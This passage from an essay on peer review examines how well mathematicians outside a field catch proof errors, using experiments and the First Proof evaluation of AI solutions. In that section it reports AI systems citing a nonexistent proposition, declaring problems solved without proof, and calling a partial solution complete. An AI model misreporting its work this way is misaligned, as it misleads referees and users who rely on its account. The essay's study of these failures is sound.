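On these figures, a single pure mathematician would have objected to the argument about five times in six, and a single applied mathematician about half the time. A gap stays out of the report whether the referee missed it or chose not to mention it, but the editor's remedy is different in each case. If applied mathematicians don't see such gaps, the editor needs another referee, but if they see them and don't mind, the editor only has to tell them how much detail the journal wants. The second situation does occur, as Greiffenhagen reports that participants in peer review sometimes disagree over whether an argument with substantial gaps counts as a proof at all.

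The experiment is fairly indirect evidence about outsiders. Applied mathematicians know calculus well, and many of them teach it, so they differed from the pure mathematicians mainly in their habits. The experiment shows that a reviewer's background can change the verdict even when the reviewer has all the necessary knowledge, but it didn't test reviewers who lacked that knowledge.

### Agreement on ordinary proofs

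The calculus argument may also have been unusually divisive. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. Participants disagreed about only two arguments, one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer. They regarded both as atypical and knew that many colleagues might judge these arguments differently.

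So mathematicians seem to agree on ordinary steps and disagree about methods on which the profession has no settled view. But the typical proofs in this study were sound, so a reviewer who approved everything would have agreed with the majority on all of them. The consensus shows that mathematicians rarely reject good proofs of a familiar kind, but not how often they accept bad ones.

*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* provides a little evidence on bad proofs. Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they each judged six short arguments. Three arguments had clear mistakes, and the other three, including the calculus argument, were open to dispute.

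| Argument | Main weakness | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If 3 divides *n*², it divides *n* (version 1) | Confused algebra and logic | 0 | 9 |
| Same theorem (version 2) | Correct steps, clumsily arranged | 7 | 11 |
| Same theorem (version 3) | Asserts the main step without a reason | 5 | 4 |
| Same theorem (version 4) | Assumes what it should prove | 0 | 11 |
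| The integral of *x*⁻¹ | Swaps a limit and an integral | 6 | 11 |
| Infinitely many primes have the form 4*k* + 1 | Relies on a false statement | 0 | 8 |

The mathematicians rejected the three clearly mistaken arguments every time. The students rejected them in 26 of 54 judgments, about as often as they would have by guessing. The two groups did not differ significantly in total reading time, so extra time doesn't explain the mathematicians' success.

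The argument about primes is the closest to what a referee has to catch, because its theorem is true and only the proof is wrong. The false step is the claim that every number leaving a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. For example, 21 leaves a remainder of 1, but its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave 3. All 12 mathematicians rejected the argument, and presumably few of them were number theorists. A general training in mathematics seems to be enough to catch a false step in elementary mathematics.

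Even a perfect score from 12 people is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 78 percent. Inglis and Alcock also counted verdicts rather than correctly identified flaws. Five of the 12 rejected the second version of the divisibility proof, although every step in it is correct. One of them complained that the student had the right ingredients in the wrong order. Rejecting the proof for that reason is a false alarm if the reviewer's job is to judge the reasoning rather than the writing.

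The mathematicians spent 45 percent of their time looking at formulas, compared with 55 percent for the students, and their eyes moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often. Inglis and Alcock interpret this as a sign that the mathematicians were working out why each line followed from the one before. A topologist can do that with a proof in number theory if they know enough to work out the reasons, but in a research paper the reason is often a fact that only people in the area know.

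Students lack the training as well as the field knowledge, so comparing them with mathematicians probably exaggerates how badly a mathematician would do in a neighboring subfield. But the results for the third version of the divisibility proof hint at a problem that outsiders may share with students. The proof goes straight from "3 divides *n*²" to "3 divides *n*" without explaining that the step is valid because 3 is prime. (The same step fails for 4, which divides 36 but not 6.) Fourteen of the 18 students rejected this version, compared with seven of the 12 mathematicians. The difference could be chance, but it is what we would expect if experts, unlike novices, supply a missing reason without noticing.

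Mathematicians disagree much more about whether a proof is good than about whether it is correct. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) asked 112 mathematicians to rate a proof from a collection of famously elegant ones, and the ratings varied widely, even for precision. One group of 51 rated the proof precise, useful and beautiful, while another group of 36 rated it low on all three. The ratings were not significantly related to research area or career stage. But only about 17 participants were applied mathematicians, so the study could easily have missed a difference like the one in the calculus experiment.

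### Answering questions from another field

The largest measured gap between specialists and outsiders comes from a test of knowledge, *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023). Experts wrote difficult four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field then tried to answer them, as did skilled people from the other fields, such as physicists answering chemistry questions. The outsiders could search the web freely but could not use AI assistants, and they spent an average of more than half an hour on each question.

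The specialists answered 65 percent of the questions correctly and the outsiders 34 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent. The gap was widest in chemistry, where specialists scored 72 percent and outsiders 31 percent. In biology, where perhaps more of the answers can be looked up, the scores were 67 and 43 percent.

Guessing makes the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose people know the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guess at random on the rest. Their accuracy *a* is then

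*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (4*a* − 1)/3.

This gives about 53 percent for the specialists and 12 percent for the outsiders. The calculation is rough, because people can often rule out one or two of the answers, but it suggests that specialists knew the answer about four times as often.

We shouldn't expect specialists to find four times as many errors as outsiders. Rein and colleagues paid question writers bonuses for questions that specialists could answer and outsiders could not, so field knowledge matters more for these questions than for a typical problem. A referee also has eight to ten hours for a paper, which leaves some time to learn unfamiliar material.

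Someone who answers a question has to find the solution, whereas a referee has the author's solution to follow, and checking a solution is often easier than finding one. It is hard to factor 8,633 by hand, for example, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633. An outsider can check a proof that spells out its steps this plainly, even if they couldn't have invented it. Many proofs leave steps out, and the referee then has to supply the missing reasoning, which is more like answering a question.

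In another respect the referee's job is harder than the test. People taking the test knew that exactly one of the four answers was right, but a referee doesn't know whether the paper contains an error, how many there are or where to look. A referee from outside the field may never think to question a doubtful lemma, even if they could answer a question about it when asked.

*GPQA* is therefore good evidence that half an hour with a search engine doesn't make up for not knowing a field, even for able people with scientific training. It is much weaker evidence about how well outsiders judge a complete argument. Even the specialists got about a third of the questions in their own fields wrong, and their accuracy rose only to 74 percent when Rein and colleagues set aside clear mistakes that the specialists recognized afterwards.

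### Scoring proposals close to home

Researchers who study grant review have measured the distance between a reviewer's expertise and the work under review much more carefully than anyone has in mathematics. However, they measured how that distance affects the scores reviewers give, and a grant proposal is a plan, so it often can't be called correct or incorrect.

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a real competition for medical research grants at a leading university. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, which produced 2,130 scores, and measured how far each proposal was from the evaluator's own published work. Random assignment prevents a bias that can arise when editors choose referees. An editor might send the most suspicious papers to the closest specialists, who would then seem harsher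 than they are.

Evaluators in the grant competition gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, perhaps because they noticed more of the weaknesses. But they could also have noticed the same weaknesses as other evaluators and taken off more points for each. To distinguish between these explanations, the organizers would have needed some proposals with known flaws and some without. The results of the *BMJ* training trial are ambiguous in a similar way.

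Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, used a better measure of whether reviewers were right. She compared committees' decisions on about 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health with the publications and citations that the research later produced. She treated a reviewer as close to an application if the reviewer had previously cited the applicant's work. Close reviewers were better at telling strong applications from weak ones, but they also favored applications in their own area. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

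Working close to a proposal's subject made evaluators harsher in one study and more generous in the other. The most likely reason is that evaluators in the university competition did not know who had written the proposals, while reviewers at the National Institutes of Health did. Those reviewers were also dividing money between fields, which gave them a reason to support their own. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, because a fashionable area may produce many citations even if its research is not especially good.

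Li's results are the best evidence that specialists notice more, because she compared their judgments with something other than other people's opinions. This advantage probably carries over to proofs, where a referee needs at least as much specialized knowledge. The bias may carry over less, since whether a lemma is false doesn't depend on who benefits from it. But a referee still has to choose which steps to spend an hour checking, and might well give a friendly author the benefit of the doubt.

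### Do outsiders know when they are out of their depth?

An outsider's report is much more useful if it identifies what the outsider could not judge. Suppose two referees can each follow six of the ten steps in a proof and find no error in those six. One recommends publication, while the other lists the four steps they could not follow. Although their detection rates are the same, only the second referee has told the editor which steps a specialist still needs to check.

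Computer science conferences often ask reviewers how well they know a paper's subject, partly because software now helps to choose the reviewers. Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023) tested such software in *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*. They asked 58 researchers to rate their expertise on papers they had recently read, from 1 (not qualified to review the paper) to 5 (able to evaluate every aspect of it). They then measured how well various programs could use a researcher's own publications to predict which of two papers the researcher was better qualified to review.

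When the researcher's ratings were far apart, the programs chose the wrong paper 12 to 30 percent of the time. When the researcher was highly qualified for both papers, the programs were wrong 36 to 43 percent of the time, not much better than chance. Those mistakes do little harm, because either paper would have a competent reviewer. Mistakes when the ratings are far apart can give a paper to an outsider, and the organizers won't know unless the reviewer tells them.

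Reviewers don't often volunteer that a proposal is outside their expertise. In 2021 the ALMA observatory in Chile asked more than 1,000 astronomers to rank one another's proposals for telescope time, in sets of ten. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 90 percent of the assignments matched the reviewer's expertise, according to both the reviewers' keywords and their own assessments. That leaves about 1,500 of the nearly 15,000 assignments that did not match, yet the observatory's staff received only eight messages about a lack of expertise. Reviewers had to rank all ten proposals anyway, and many may have felt that they knew enough to do so. But the organizers would have known very little about the problem if they had not asked every reviewer directly.

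All of these ratings are reviewers' own judgments of how qualified they are. Stelmakh and colleagues have good reason to prefer them to guesses from a title and abstract, since the people giving the ratings had already read the papers. But the study didn't test whether someone with a rating of 5 finds more errors than someone with a rating of 2. If experts are poor judges of their own knowledge, a confident outsider could choose the same rating as a cautious specialist.

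Some reviewers object to things they don't understand. *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024) compares human and AI reviews of papers on language processing, using annotators' judgments of which passages in the reviews were deficient. One significant fault in the human reviews was criticism that showed a lack of knowledge of the field. Such criticism may well be a false alarm, and the author has to spend time answering it. Another major fault was raising a concern that the paper had already dealt with, which specialists can also do if they read impatiently.

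The AI reviews largely avoided inexpert statements, but only because they were superficial and could have applied to almost any paper. Human reviewers working outside their field can also avoid such statements by keeping their comments general. An editor who judged reviewers only by their false alarms would reward them for doing so.

Mathematicians can more honestly ask the author to explain a step. Referees do this all the time, and in theoretical computer science they can say that they didn't follow the proofs. There is also some evidence that mathematicians know when their approval is unreliable. In the calculus experiment, participants who accepted the argument were less confident than those who rejected it. This makes sense, because someone who rejects a proof can usually point to a problem, while someone who accepts it knows only that they haven't found one. It would be more useful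 to know whether outsiders' confidence falls as quickly as their accuracy, but none of these studies measured both.

### What specialists overlook

Specialists also miss errors, sometimes because of the same knowledge that makes them good reviewers. As Granville explains, an expert can recognize the more or less standard parts of a proof and concentrate on the rest, so an error in a part that looks standard may get no attention.

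Several of the errors that referees missed fit this description, including the false theorem about storing a program's earlier results and the flaw in the security proof of the encryption method OCB2. One of the two people who found the OCB2 flaw had published work on the same construction nine years earlier.

These cases show that specialists can share a false assumption, but not that outsiders would have done better. Very few outsiders read such proofs, so we don't know how many would have questioned the assumption and how many would have given up before reaching it. People also remember the errors that fooled experts, but nobody keeps a list of the errors that a specialist caught quickly and an outsider would have missed.

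A specialist may also have a stake in the result. The favoritism that Li found need not be dishonest, since people presumably believe that the area they chose to work in is important. In mathematics, a referee's own theorems may depend on the paper, or the author may have beaten the referee to the result. Such stakes can make a referee less careful, but they can also give the referee a strong reason to check the proof, either to make sure a theorem is safe to build on or to find a mistake in a rival's work. An editor might reasonably ignore a rival's opinion of the paper's importance but should take a specific objection to a lemma seriously, since other people can check it.

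Specialists could therefore find more errors on average while outsiders still find some that specialists miss. Suppose a set of papers contains ten errors. Seven can be found only with knowledge of the field, and three are hidden by an assumption that everyone in the field shares. If specialists catch five of the seven and none of the three, their detection rate is 50 percent. If outsiders catch one of the seven and two of the three, theirs is 30 percent. An experiment that reported only these two rates would make outsiders look simply worse at finding errors, even though two of the three errors they caught were ones that no specialist had found.

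## Which errors does an outsider miss, and which can they catch?

Outsiders can catch errors that conflict with something any trained researcher can calculate or look up. They tend to miss errors that conflict only with what people in the field know. Outsiders could find many other errors with enough work, but they have no particular reason to look for them.

### Knowing where to look

Experts in a small field are often each other's collaborators or competitors, so Granville asks whether editors should choose impartial non-experts instead. He thinks non-experts would struggle in practice, because new work often relies on several advances from the past few years that the referee must learn first. This is a problem even for a careful reader, who in principle should be able to follow a paper that builds logically on the published literature. A top journal recently sent him a 104-page paper that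 built on several hundred pages published in the previous five years. Refereeing it took him weeks, even though he is an expert and trusted the authors enough not to check every detail. A non-expert would have to become partly an expert to do it properly.

An outsider also doesn't know which steps tend to go wrong. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, ten of them difficult, and a referee has time to check 20 closely. Suppose too that an outsider is as good as a specialist at judging any step they check. The specialist checks the ten difficult steps and ten of the others, while an outsider who can't tell them apart checks 20 at random. If the error is in a difficult step, the specialist is certain to check that step, and the outsider has a 20 percent chance of doing so. If the error is in a routine step, the outsider's chance is still 20 percent and the specialist's falls to 11 percent. The specialist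 does better overall if more than a tenth of errors are in difficult steps, which seems very likely.

Nobody can check everything in a long proof. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof and peer review, correctness is what referees are least able to guarantee for such proofs, although the public thinks of refereeing as a check on it.

Experts can also check a result by a different method from the author's. James Maynard's work on small gaps between prime numbers required a polynomial in 105 variables for which a certain quantity is greater than 4. Andrew Granville, who had thought about similar questions for many years, was skeptical when Maynard told him. He repeated the calculation as Maynard suggested, then tried variations of it, in case Maynard's persuasive writing had led him to miss a mistake. A careful outsider with a computer could have repeated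 the calculation, but would not have known which variations should give the same answer.

Outsiders can easily miss the misuse of a result from a cited paper. An author may say on page 3 that every function in the paper is very smooth and dies away quickly, then state a lemma on page 12 for "every function *f*". Someone else quotes the lemma word for word and applies it to a function with a jump, which the earlier assumption rules out. Granville points out that a non-expert might confirm that the quotation is accurate but is unlikely to read the whole cited paper. An expert may not read it either, but has a better sense of when such a lemma is likely to hold.

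Granville argues from his experience as an editor and referee and gives no counts. But his account fits the comparisons of experts inside and outside their fields, and it explains why an able, conscientious outsider can still miss many errors.

### Gaps and repairable errors

Authors write for experts and leave out steps that experts can supply. In *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* (2023), the philosopher William D'Alessandro draws partly on Andersen's interviews with mathematicians about such omissions. He calls a gap benign if it is clear what is missing and a knowledgeable reader can fill it in with little creativity, though perhaps with considerable effort. A proof is transferable if a typical expert can become convinced of the theorem from the proof and what they already know.

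Both definitions depend on the reader, since a gap that is benign for a number theorist may stop a topologist. An outsider may also assume that experts know how to fill a gap that nobody can fill, and so not report it.

D'Alessandro calls a proof broken if it contains what amounts to a fatal error, and fixable if other experts could correct it without significant new mathematics. Some proofs are both, probably including Camille Jordan's proof that a closed curve which never crosses itself divides the plane into exactly two regions. Mathematicians thought for some time that Jordan's proof was hopeless, but many now consider its flaws modest and its idea right. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, about three-dimensional spaces, also contained incorrect statements, which other mathematicians could correct using Perelman's own methods.

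D'Alessandro concludes that mathematicians don't really require a proof to be transferable, that is, able to convince a reader by itself. They accept some broken proofs, even though the reader has to notice the error and devise a repair. One might object that devising a repair is new mathematics, so no broken proof is fixable. He replies that seeing how to apply existing techniques is different from creating new ones.

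This is a convincing description of what mathematicians do. But judging whether a proof is fixable requires knowledge of the field, and the history of Jordan's proof shows that even experts can get it wrong. An outsider who correctly reports an error usually can't say how much it matters. Specialists may then dismiss the report because they think they know the repair, and they will probably be right most of the time.

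### Thirty-nine solutions by AI systems

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that they have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four systems on ten problems, from computability theory to metric geometry. The systems produced 39 solutions because one failed on one problem for technical reasons. Thirty expert referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June 2026. Two or three of them judged each solution without knowing which system had written it.

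The editors then rated five solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to twelve and major revisions to three, and rejected nineteen. To decide whether a mathematical error was minor, referees considered whether they would trust someone with the relevant knowledge to fix it without anyone checking the correction. This is close to D'Alessandro's distinction between routine and substantial repairs.

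First Proof published the referees' reports, which show what kinds of error the specialists found. The table sorts these errors by the knowledge a reader needs to spot them, starting with the least specialized. A label such as 4D means system D's solution to Problem 4.

| Kind of error | What a reader needs to see it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or scaling | School algebra and patience | 4D |
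| Missing case | A clear idea of what the claim covers | 6D |
| False lemma with a simple counterexample | Enough background to try the lemma on examples | 3B |
| Citation that does not support the claim | The cited paper and the ability to interpret it | 4C, 5C |
| Hypothesis that fails in this setting | Knowledge of what the hypothesis is for | 2D |
| False belief shared by the field | A reason to doubt it | None known |

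All the referees were specialists, so the middle column is a judgment about what a reader would need, not a measurement of what outsiders found.

### Errors that a calculation can expose

In Problem 4, Larry Guth asked for a proof of certain inequalities between the side lengths of two four-dimensional rectangles. On the first page of 4D, the system stated two inequalities that are both false. Multiplying all the side lengths by *c* multiplies the left side of each inequality by *c*⁴ and the right side by *c*⁵, so whichever side is supposed to be larger, the inequality fails for rectangles that are large enough or small enough.

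Guth's own inequalities pass this test. In one, the left side is a product of four lengths, and the exponents on the right side are 1, 1/2, 3/2 and 1, which also add up to four. A physicist who habitually checks units could have rejected 4D without knowing any metric geometry. They would only have had to notice that enlarging both rectangles together doesn't violate the problem's assumptions.

Catching a sign error takes even less knowledge, because anyone who redoes the calculation can notice it. According to Retraction Watch, the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew from its October 2026 release, which Leech and colleagues counted, contained a sign error. OpenAI withdrew the manuscripts only after publishing them, so the error was published even though any careful reader could have caught it.

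An outsider can also notice a missing case. In 6D, the system divided the proof into cases, solved an easy one and made no progress on the central difficulty. It then used an unjustified claim to declare the problem solved. A reader from another field can compare the cases listed with the cases proved. But if the list is incomplete, the reader may need to know every kind of object the theorem covers to notice what is missing.

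Problem 3 shows how an outsider can test a general statement. Suppose we divide a total weight of 1 among several coins, each of which lands heads with probability *p*. For which values of *p* do the heads carry a weight of at least *p* with probability at least *p*? Try three equal weights and *p* = 0.4. The heads carry enough weight only if at least two coins land heads, and the probability of that is

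3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

This is less than 0.4, so the answer can't include *p* = 0.4. Anyone who has taken a course in probability can do this calculation.

The argument in 3B relied on a lemma that the referees disproved with an explicit counterexample. An outsider who knows some probability theory could check the counterexample, though finding it would be harder. In 3C, a different system relied on a similar lemma. The referees noted that replacing its strict inequality with a weaker one would give a form of an open conjecture. A specialist who knows this will immediately doubt that the lemma is an established result, while an outsider who tries a few examples and finds no counterexample learns much less.

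### Citations and hypotheses

In 4C, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the one it was supposed to prove. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, which contains no such statement, and then deduced the answer in a few lines. All three referees noticed. An outsider could have noticed too by looking up the proposition, and might have wondered why Guth would pose a problem he had already solved.

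A wrong citation does not always invalidate a proof, however. In 2C, ChatGPT credited a smooth construction of a Möbius band to Michael Sadowsky, whose construction was less smooth than claimed. Other mathematicians had found a smooth one in 1977, so the argument still held and the editors asked only for minor revisions. An outsider could have found both mistakes by checking the citations, but would have needed some knowledge of the literature to see that only one of them invalidates the proof.

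The error in 5C is harder to see. Problem 5 asks whether a randomly changing system has at most one stationary distribution, meaning a distribution that stays the same as the system evolves. At the decisive step, ChatGPT cited a result that holds for almost every starting state and claimed that it holds for every one. The whole difficulty of the problem is in getting from almost every state to every state, even though the difference sounds negligible.

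Suppose a lamp stays on if it is on and stays off if it is off. "Always on" is a stationary distribution, and under it the lamp has probability zero of being off. The lamp therefore stays on from almost every starting state, where "almost every" excludes states with probability zero. But "always off" is also a stationary distribution. A statement about almost every state under one stationary distribution can't rule out a second one that puts all its probability on the excluded states.

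Abouzaid and colleagues write that this error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate". An outsider who read the cited source would see the word "almost" but could easily take it for a technicality, as it often is. The one clue was that ChatGPT had called the stronger property the "key point". An outsider who knew to distrust a key point supported only by a citation could have asked a specialist about it.

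In 2D, the system applied a theorem whose hypothesis was not met. Richard Schwartz had proved that a smooth paper Möbius band, which bends without stretching, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. His problem for First Proof is a variation in which the maps stretch some edges and shrink others. It is plain from the problem statement that lengths change, so an outsider could catch this error if they knew that the theorem requires lengths to stay the same, which a specialist knows without looking it up.

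### Detail in the wrong places

The referees repeatedly found that the AI systems wrote out routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones. In 9B, for example, the justification given for one step was that (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1. The answer to 8C was mostly lucid, but it covered easy material at length and the most important step in one vague paragraph. That paragraph relied on standard arguments that were not sufficient to prove the claim, and cited important books and papers that were irrelevant to it.

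This is especially misleading for outsiders because human authors mostly skip steps that experts find easy, so an outsider can take a brief explanation as weak evidence that the step is routine. In these solutions, a brief explanation was more likely to mean that the system had no proof. An outsider who checked most of the lines in 8C would have found them correct and might have become more confident in the solution.

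One remedy is to mark every step that relies on a citation or on the word "standard" and ask a specialist about those steps. Judging by the editors' summaries, nine of the 22 solutions that needed major revisions or were rejected relied at a decisive point on a source or known theorem that did not justify the step. The systems themselves described five of the 22 as incomplete, including one of those nine. Any reader can recognize such an admission, although the system that wrote 9D said at the start that its solution was partial and then went on as if it were complete.

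Asking about every such step would produce false alarms. In 9A, the system described results as standard when they came from recent papers, but the mathematics was right. Even specialists can be unsure about a sound step. One referee of 2B marked a step as unclear, though it follows immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. A reader from outside geometry who knew the formula would have had no trouble with the step.

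The solutions also show why a specialist may be too forgiving. In 7B, the system used "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees assumed it meant a condition in the problem statement and, on that reading, judged the solution correct. They were probably right, but an outsider might not have guessed the intended meaning and would have had to ask, which can reveal that an author has no consistent meaning in mind.

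For 8A, reading the cited papers would not have been enough to judge the solution. The system claimed that a certain fact was in the literature and cited two works, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. A patient outsider could perhaps have found that out. The specialists also knew that the fact was not in the literature. They thought it was probably true, spent a lot of time looking for a proof, and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

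### Errors the referees may have missed

These reports show which errors the specialists agreed on, but not how many they all missed. If every referee overlooked an error, it may be in one of the five solutions that the editors called essentially flawless. A referee of 6B, one of those five, warned that its technical arguments were "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

The referees had some advantages over an ordinary journal referee. No solution was longer than 12 pages, and the problems had known answers, which many of the reports compare with the AI solutions. In 1D and 8D, the systems tried to prove false statements, so a reader who knew the right answer could reject the proofs without finding the faulty step. But the referees had only two days, and some had to judge several solutions.

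First Proof's first batch, in February 2026, shows that early expert opinion can be wrong. The organizers let anyone submit solutions and did not grade them formally. According to The Sociable, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that, based on expert feedback, at least six of the company's ten solutions had a high chance of being correct. One of the six was the solution to Problem 2. After reading the organizers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians, OpenAI accepted in *First Proof submissions* (2026) that this proof is incorrect.

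Pachocki had claimed only a high chance of correctness, which is compatible with one failure in six. But "feedback from experts" is hard to interpret, because we don't know how close those experts were to the subject of Problem 2 or how thoroughly they had read the proof. Checking was difficult for everyone. Scientific American called the vast bulk of the submissions from all participants "very convincing nonsense", and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet.

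The systems have improved since then. In the third batch, which First Proof (2026) published on October 14, the best system solved nine of ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used on its own, solved seven. The organizers now subtract points for wrong answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system based on Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer five of the problems, which spares referees from having to find the errors in a bad proof.

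First Proof also found that the leading models cite the literature substantially better than before, although only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. If invented theorems become rare sooner than mistakes like the one in 5C, there will be fewer errors, but outsiders will be able to catch a smaller share of them. We can't yet tell from the third batch whether this is happening, because the citation ratings cover missing credit as well as false support.

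### When everyone is an outsider

Sometimes a proof is so unfamiliar that it has hardly any specialists. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof of the *abc* conjecture, a statement about whole numbers with *a* + *b* = *c*. He had written about 500 pages in a mathematical language of his own and declined to explain them in more standard terms. Granville recounts that most of the people who would normally judge such a proof were unwilling to study the new theory from the beginning.

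A reader who can't follow a proof may still be able to test its conclusion. Vesselin Dimitrov deduced a more usable version of Mochizuki's result and found counterexamples, which showed that the original claim was false. A reader can check a counterexample without understanding all 500 pages. But Mochizuki then weakened one claim so that Dimitrov's example no longer applied, and the test could not show whether the revised proof was right.

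Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix translated enough of Mochizuki's argument into familiar language to look for the decisive step. They could not see how to get past Corollary 3.12 and visited him in Kyoto in 2018 to discuss it. He replied that they had oversimplified his theory, and they wrote in a published report that small modifications would not rescue the proof. Both are experts in the surrounding field, which made their objection hard to ignore. When a less prominent outsider objects, an author can give the same reply, and an editor who understands neither side has no good way to tell whether the reply is fair.

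### Errors that specialists missed

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries have different colors. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood showed that the argument fails.

Kempe imagined the smallest map that needs five colors. Such a map must contain a country with at most five neighbors. If we set that country aside, four colors are enough for the rest. If the country's neighbors use only three colors, we can give it the fourth. If they use all four, Kempe tried to free one by recoloring. For example, he started from a red neighbor, followed the chain of red and blue countries connected to it, and swapped the two colors along the chain. This turns the neighbor blue and frees red, unless the chain leads to another neighbor that was already blue. In that case the chain forms a barrier, and Kempe could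 safely swap the other two colors on one side of it.

When a region has five neighbors that use all four colors, one color appears twice, and Kempe sometimes made two color swaps to free it. Either swap works alone, but the first can break the barrier that the second relies on. Heawood exposed the problem with a map on which the two swaps interfere.

A patient reader with colored pencils can follow Heawood's example, so this error belongs near the top of the table, among false statements with simple counterexamples. It still lasted eleven years. Many people know enough to find an error like this, but they also need to suspect the right step, and each of Kempe's swaps looks fine on its own.

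Repairing the proof was much harder than refuting it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, again by ruling out a smallest counterexample. Granville notes that they used a computer to deal with 1,478 configurations. In D'Alessandro's terms, Kempe's proof was broken and not fixable, but a specialist in 1890 could easily have expected a quick repair.

The mistakes in Daniel Biss's *Annals of Mathematics* paper lasted for a different reason. Experts had found his results plausible, and Granville asks whether experts think so similarly that they accept plausible claims too readily. He also observes that, in abstract subjects, definitions and the simplest arguments often get the least scrutiny. In 2017, a different journal retracted another of Biss's papers, fifteen years after publishing it, because its definitions were ambiguous and most of its results were false. An outsider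 might have noticed the ambiguity, because they would have had to read the definitions to understand the rest of the paper. But Nikolai Mnev, who found the mistakes in the *Annals* paper, seems to have been an expert. He told Biss and other specialists privately, then waited four years before warning everyone else.

Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, discovered that some of his work with Mikhail Kapranov contained fatal mistakes and even had counterexamples. In a passage Granville quotes, he explained that such errors survive because a trusted author's technical argument is "hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct.

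An argument's resemblance to other arguments would not reassure an outsider who had never seen them. But the author's reputation and the difficulty of checking would probably discourage an outsider from checking even more than a specialist. Voevodsky took 15 years to acknowledge a mistake that Carlos Simpson had pointed out, because he wanted to understand where his intuition had gone wrong and did not want to worry about a detail that might be correctable. An outsider who raised the same objection would be unlikely to have got a faster answer.

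## Can a panel check what no single member can?

If an editor can't find one person who can check a whole argument, they can ask several people instead. A panel may catch far more errors than any one member would, but only if the members don't all miss the same ones.

### How much do extra reviewers help?

Suppose, for illustration, that each of five reviewers catches 30 percent of the errors in a paper, roughly the rate in the *BMJ* experiments. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss an error is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so the panel catches about 83 percent of the errors.

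Now suppose that half of the errors are invisible to all five reviewers, perhaps because they trained in the same field and share an assumption, and that each reviewer catches 60 percent of the rest. Each still catches 30 percent overall, but the panel catches only

0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵) ≈ 0.495,

or about 50 percent. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would achieve almost nothing, since even a hundred of them could not find the invisible half.

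Comparing the reviewers' reports does not reveal errors that the whole panel is unable to see. Suppose a paper contains 100 errors and two reviewers each report 30. If they miss errors independently, about nine errors will appear in both reports. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two incomplete counts by multiplying the counts and dividing by the overlap, which here gives 30 × 30 / 9 = 100 errors, the correct total. If half of the errors are invisible to the whole panel, the overlap will be about 18, and the same method gives 50 because it counts only the errors that the panel can see. Close agreement between reviewers can therefore mean that they have found nearly everything or that they are all overlooking the same things.

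Reviewers from different fields are less likely to share an assumption, and together they understand more of the argument. Suppose an argument has three parts, each from a different field and each with the same number of errors. A specialist catches 60 percent of the errors in their own part and 10 percent of those in the other two parts, and misses are again independent.

| Panel of three | Errors within a part that it catches | Interface errors that it catches |
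|---|---|---|
| One specialist per part, all reading everything | 68% | 27% |
| Three specialists from the same field, all reading everything | 49% | 27% |
| One specialist per part, each reading only that part | 60% | 0% |

A panel with one specialist per part misses an error with probability 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 32 percent. Three specialists from the same field catch 94 percent of the errors in the part they know but 27 percent of those in the other two. If every member spots interface errors at the outsider's rate of 10 percent, the panel catches 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent, of them, whatever fields its members come from.

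That assumption could make the 27 percent figure too low or too high. A number theorist who knows that an estimate holds only for odd numbers may quickly notice when a later part applies it to even ones. But members may also assume that someone else is checking how the parts fit together, in which case the true rate is below 27 percent.

Suppose the editor can add a fourth reviewer to a panel with one specialist per part. Another specialist in one of the three fields would raise the detection rate from 68 to 76 percent for errors within a part, and from 27 to 34 percent for interface errors. The editor could instead add someone whose main job is to check how each part uses the others. If that person catches 60 percent of interface errors and 10 percent of the rest, both rates become 71 percent. This is the better choice if more than about one error in eight is an interface error, but nobody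 has measured the proportion.

### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74 percent, the density of a pyramid of cannonballs. The proof reduces the problem to a finite list of possible counterexamples and eliminates them one at a time. It combines some 250 pages of text with three gigabytes of computer work, including about 100,000 optimization problems.

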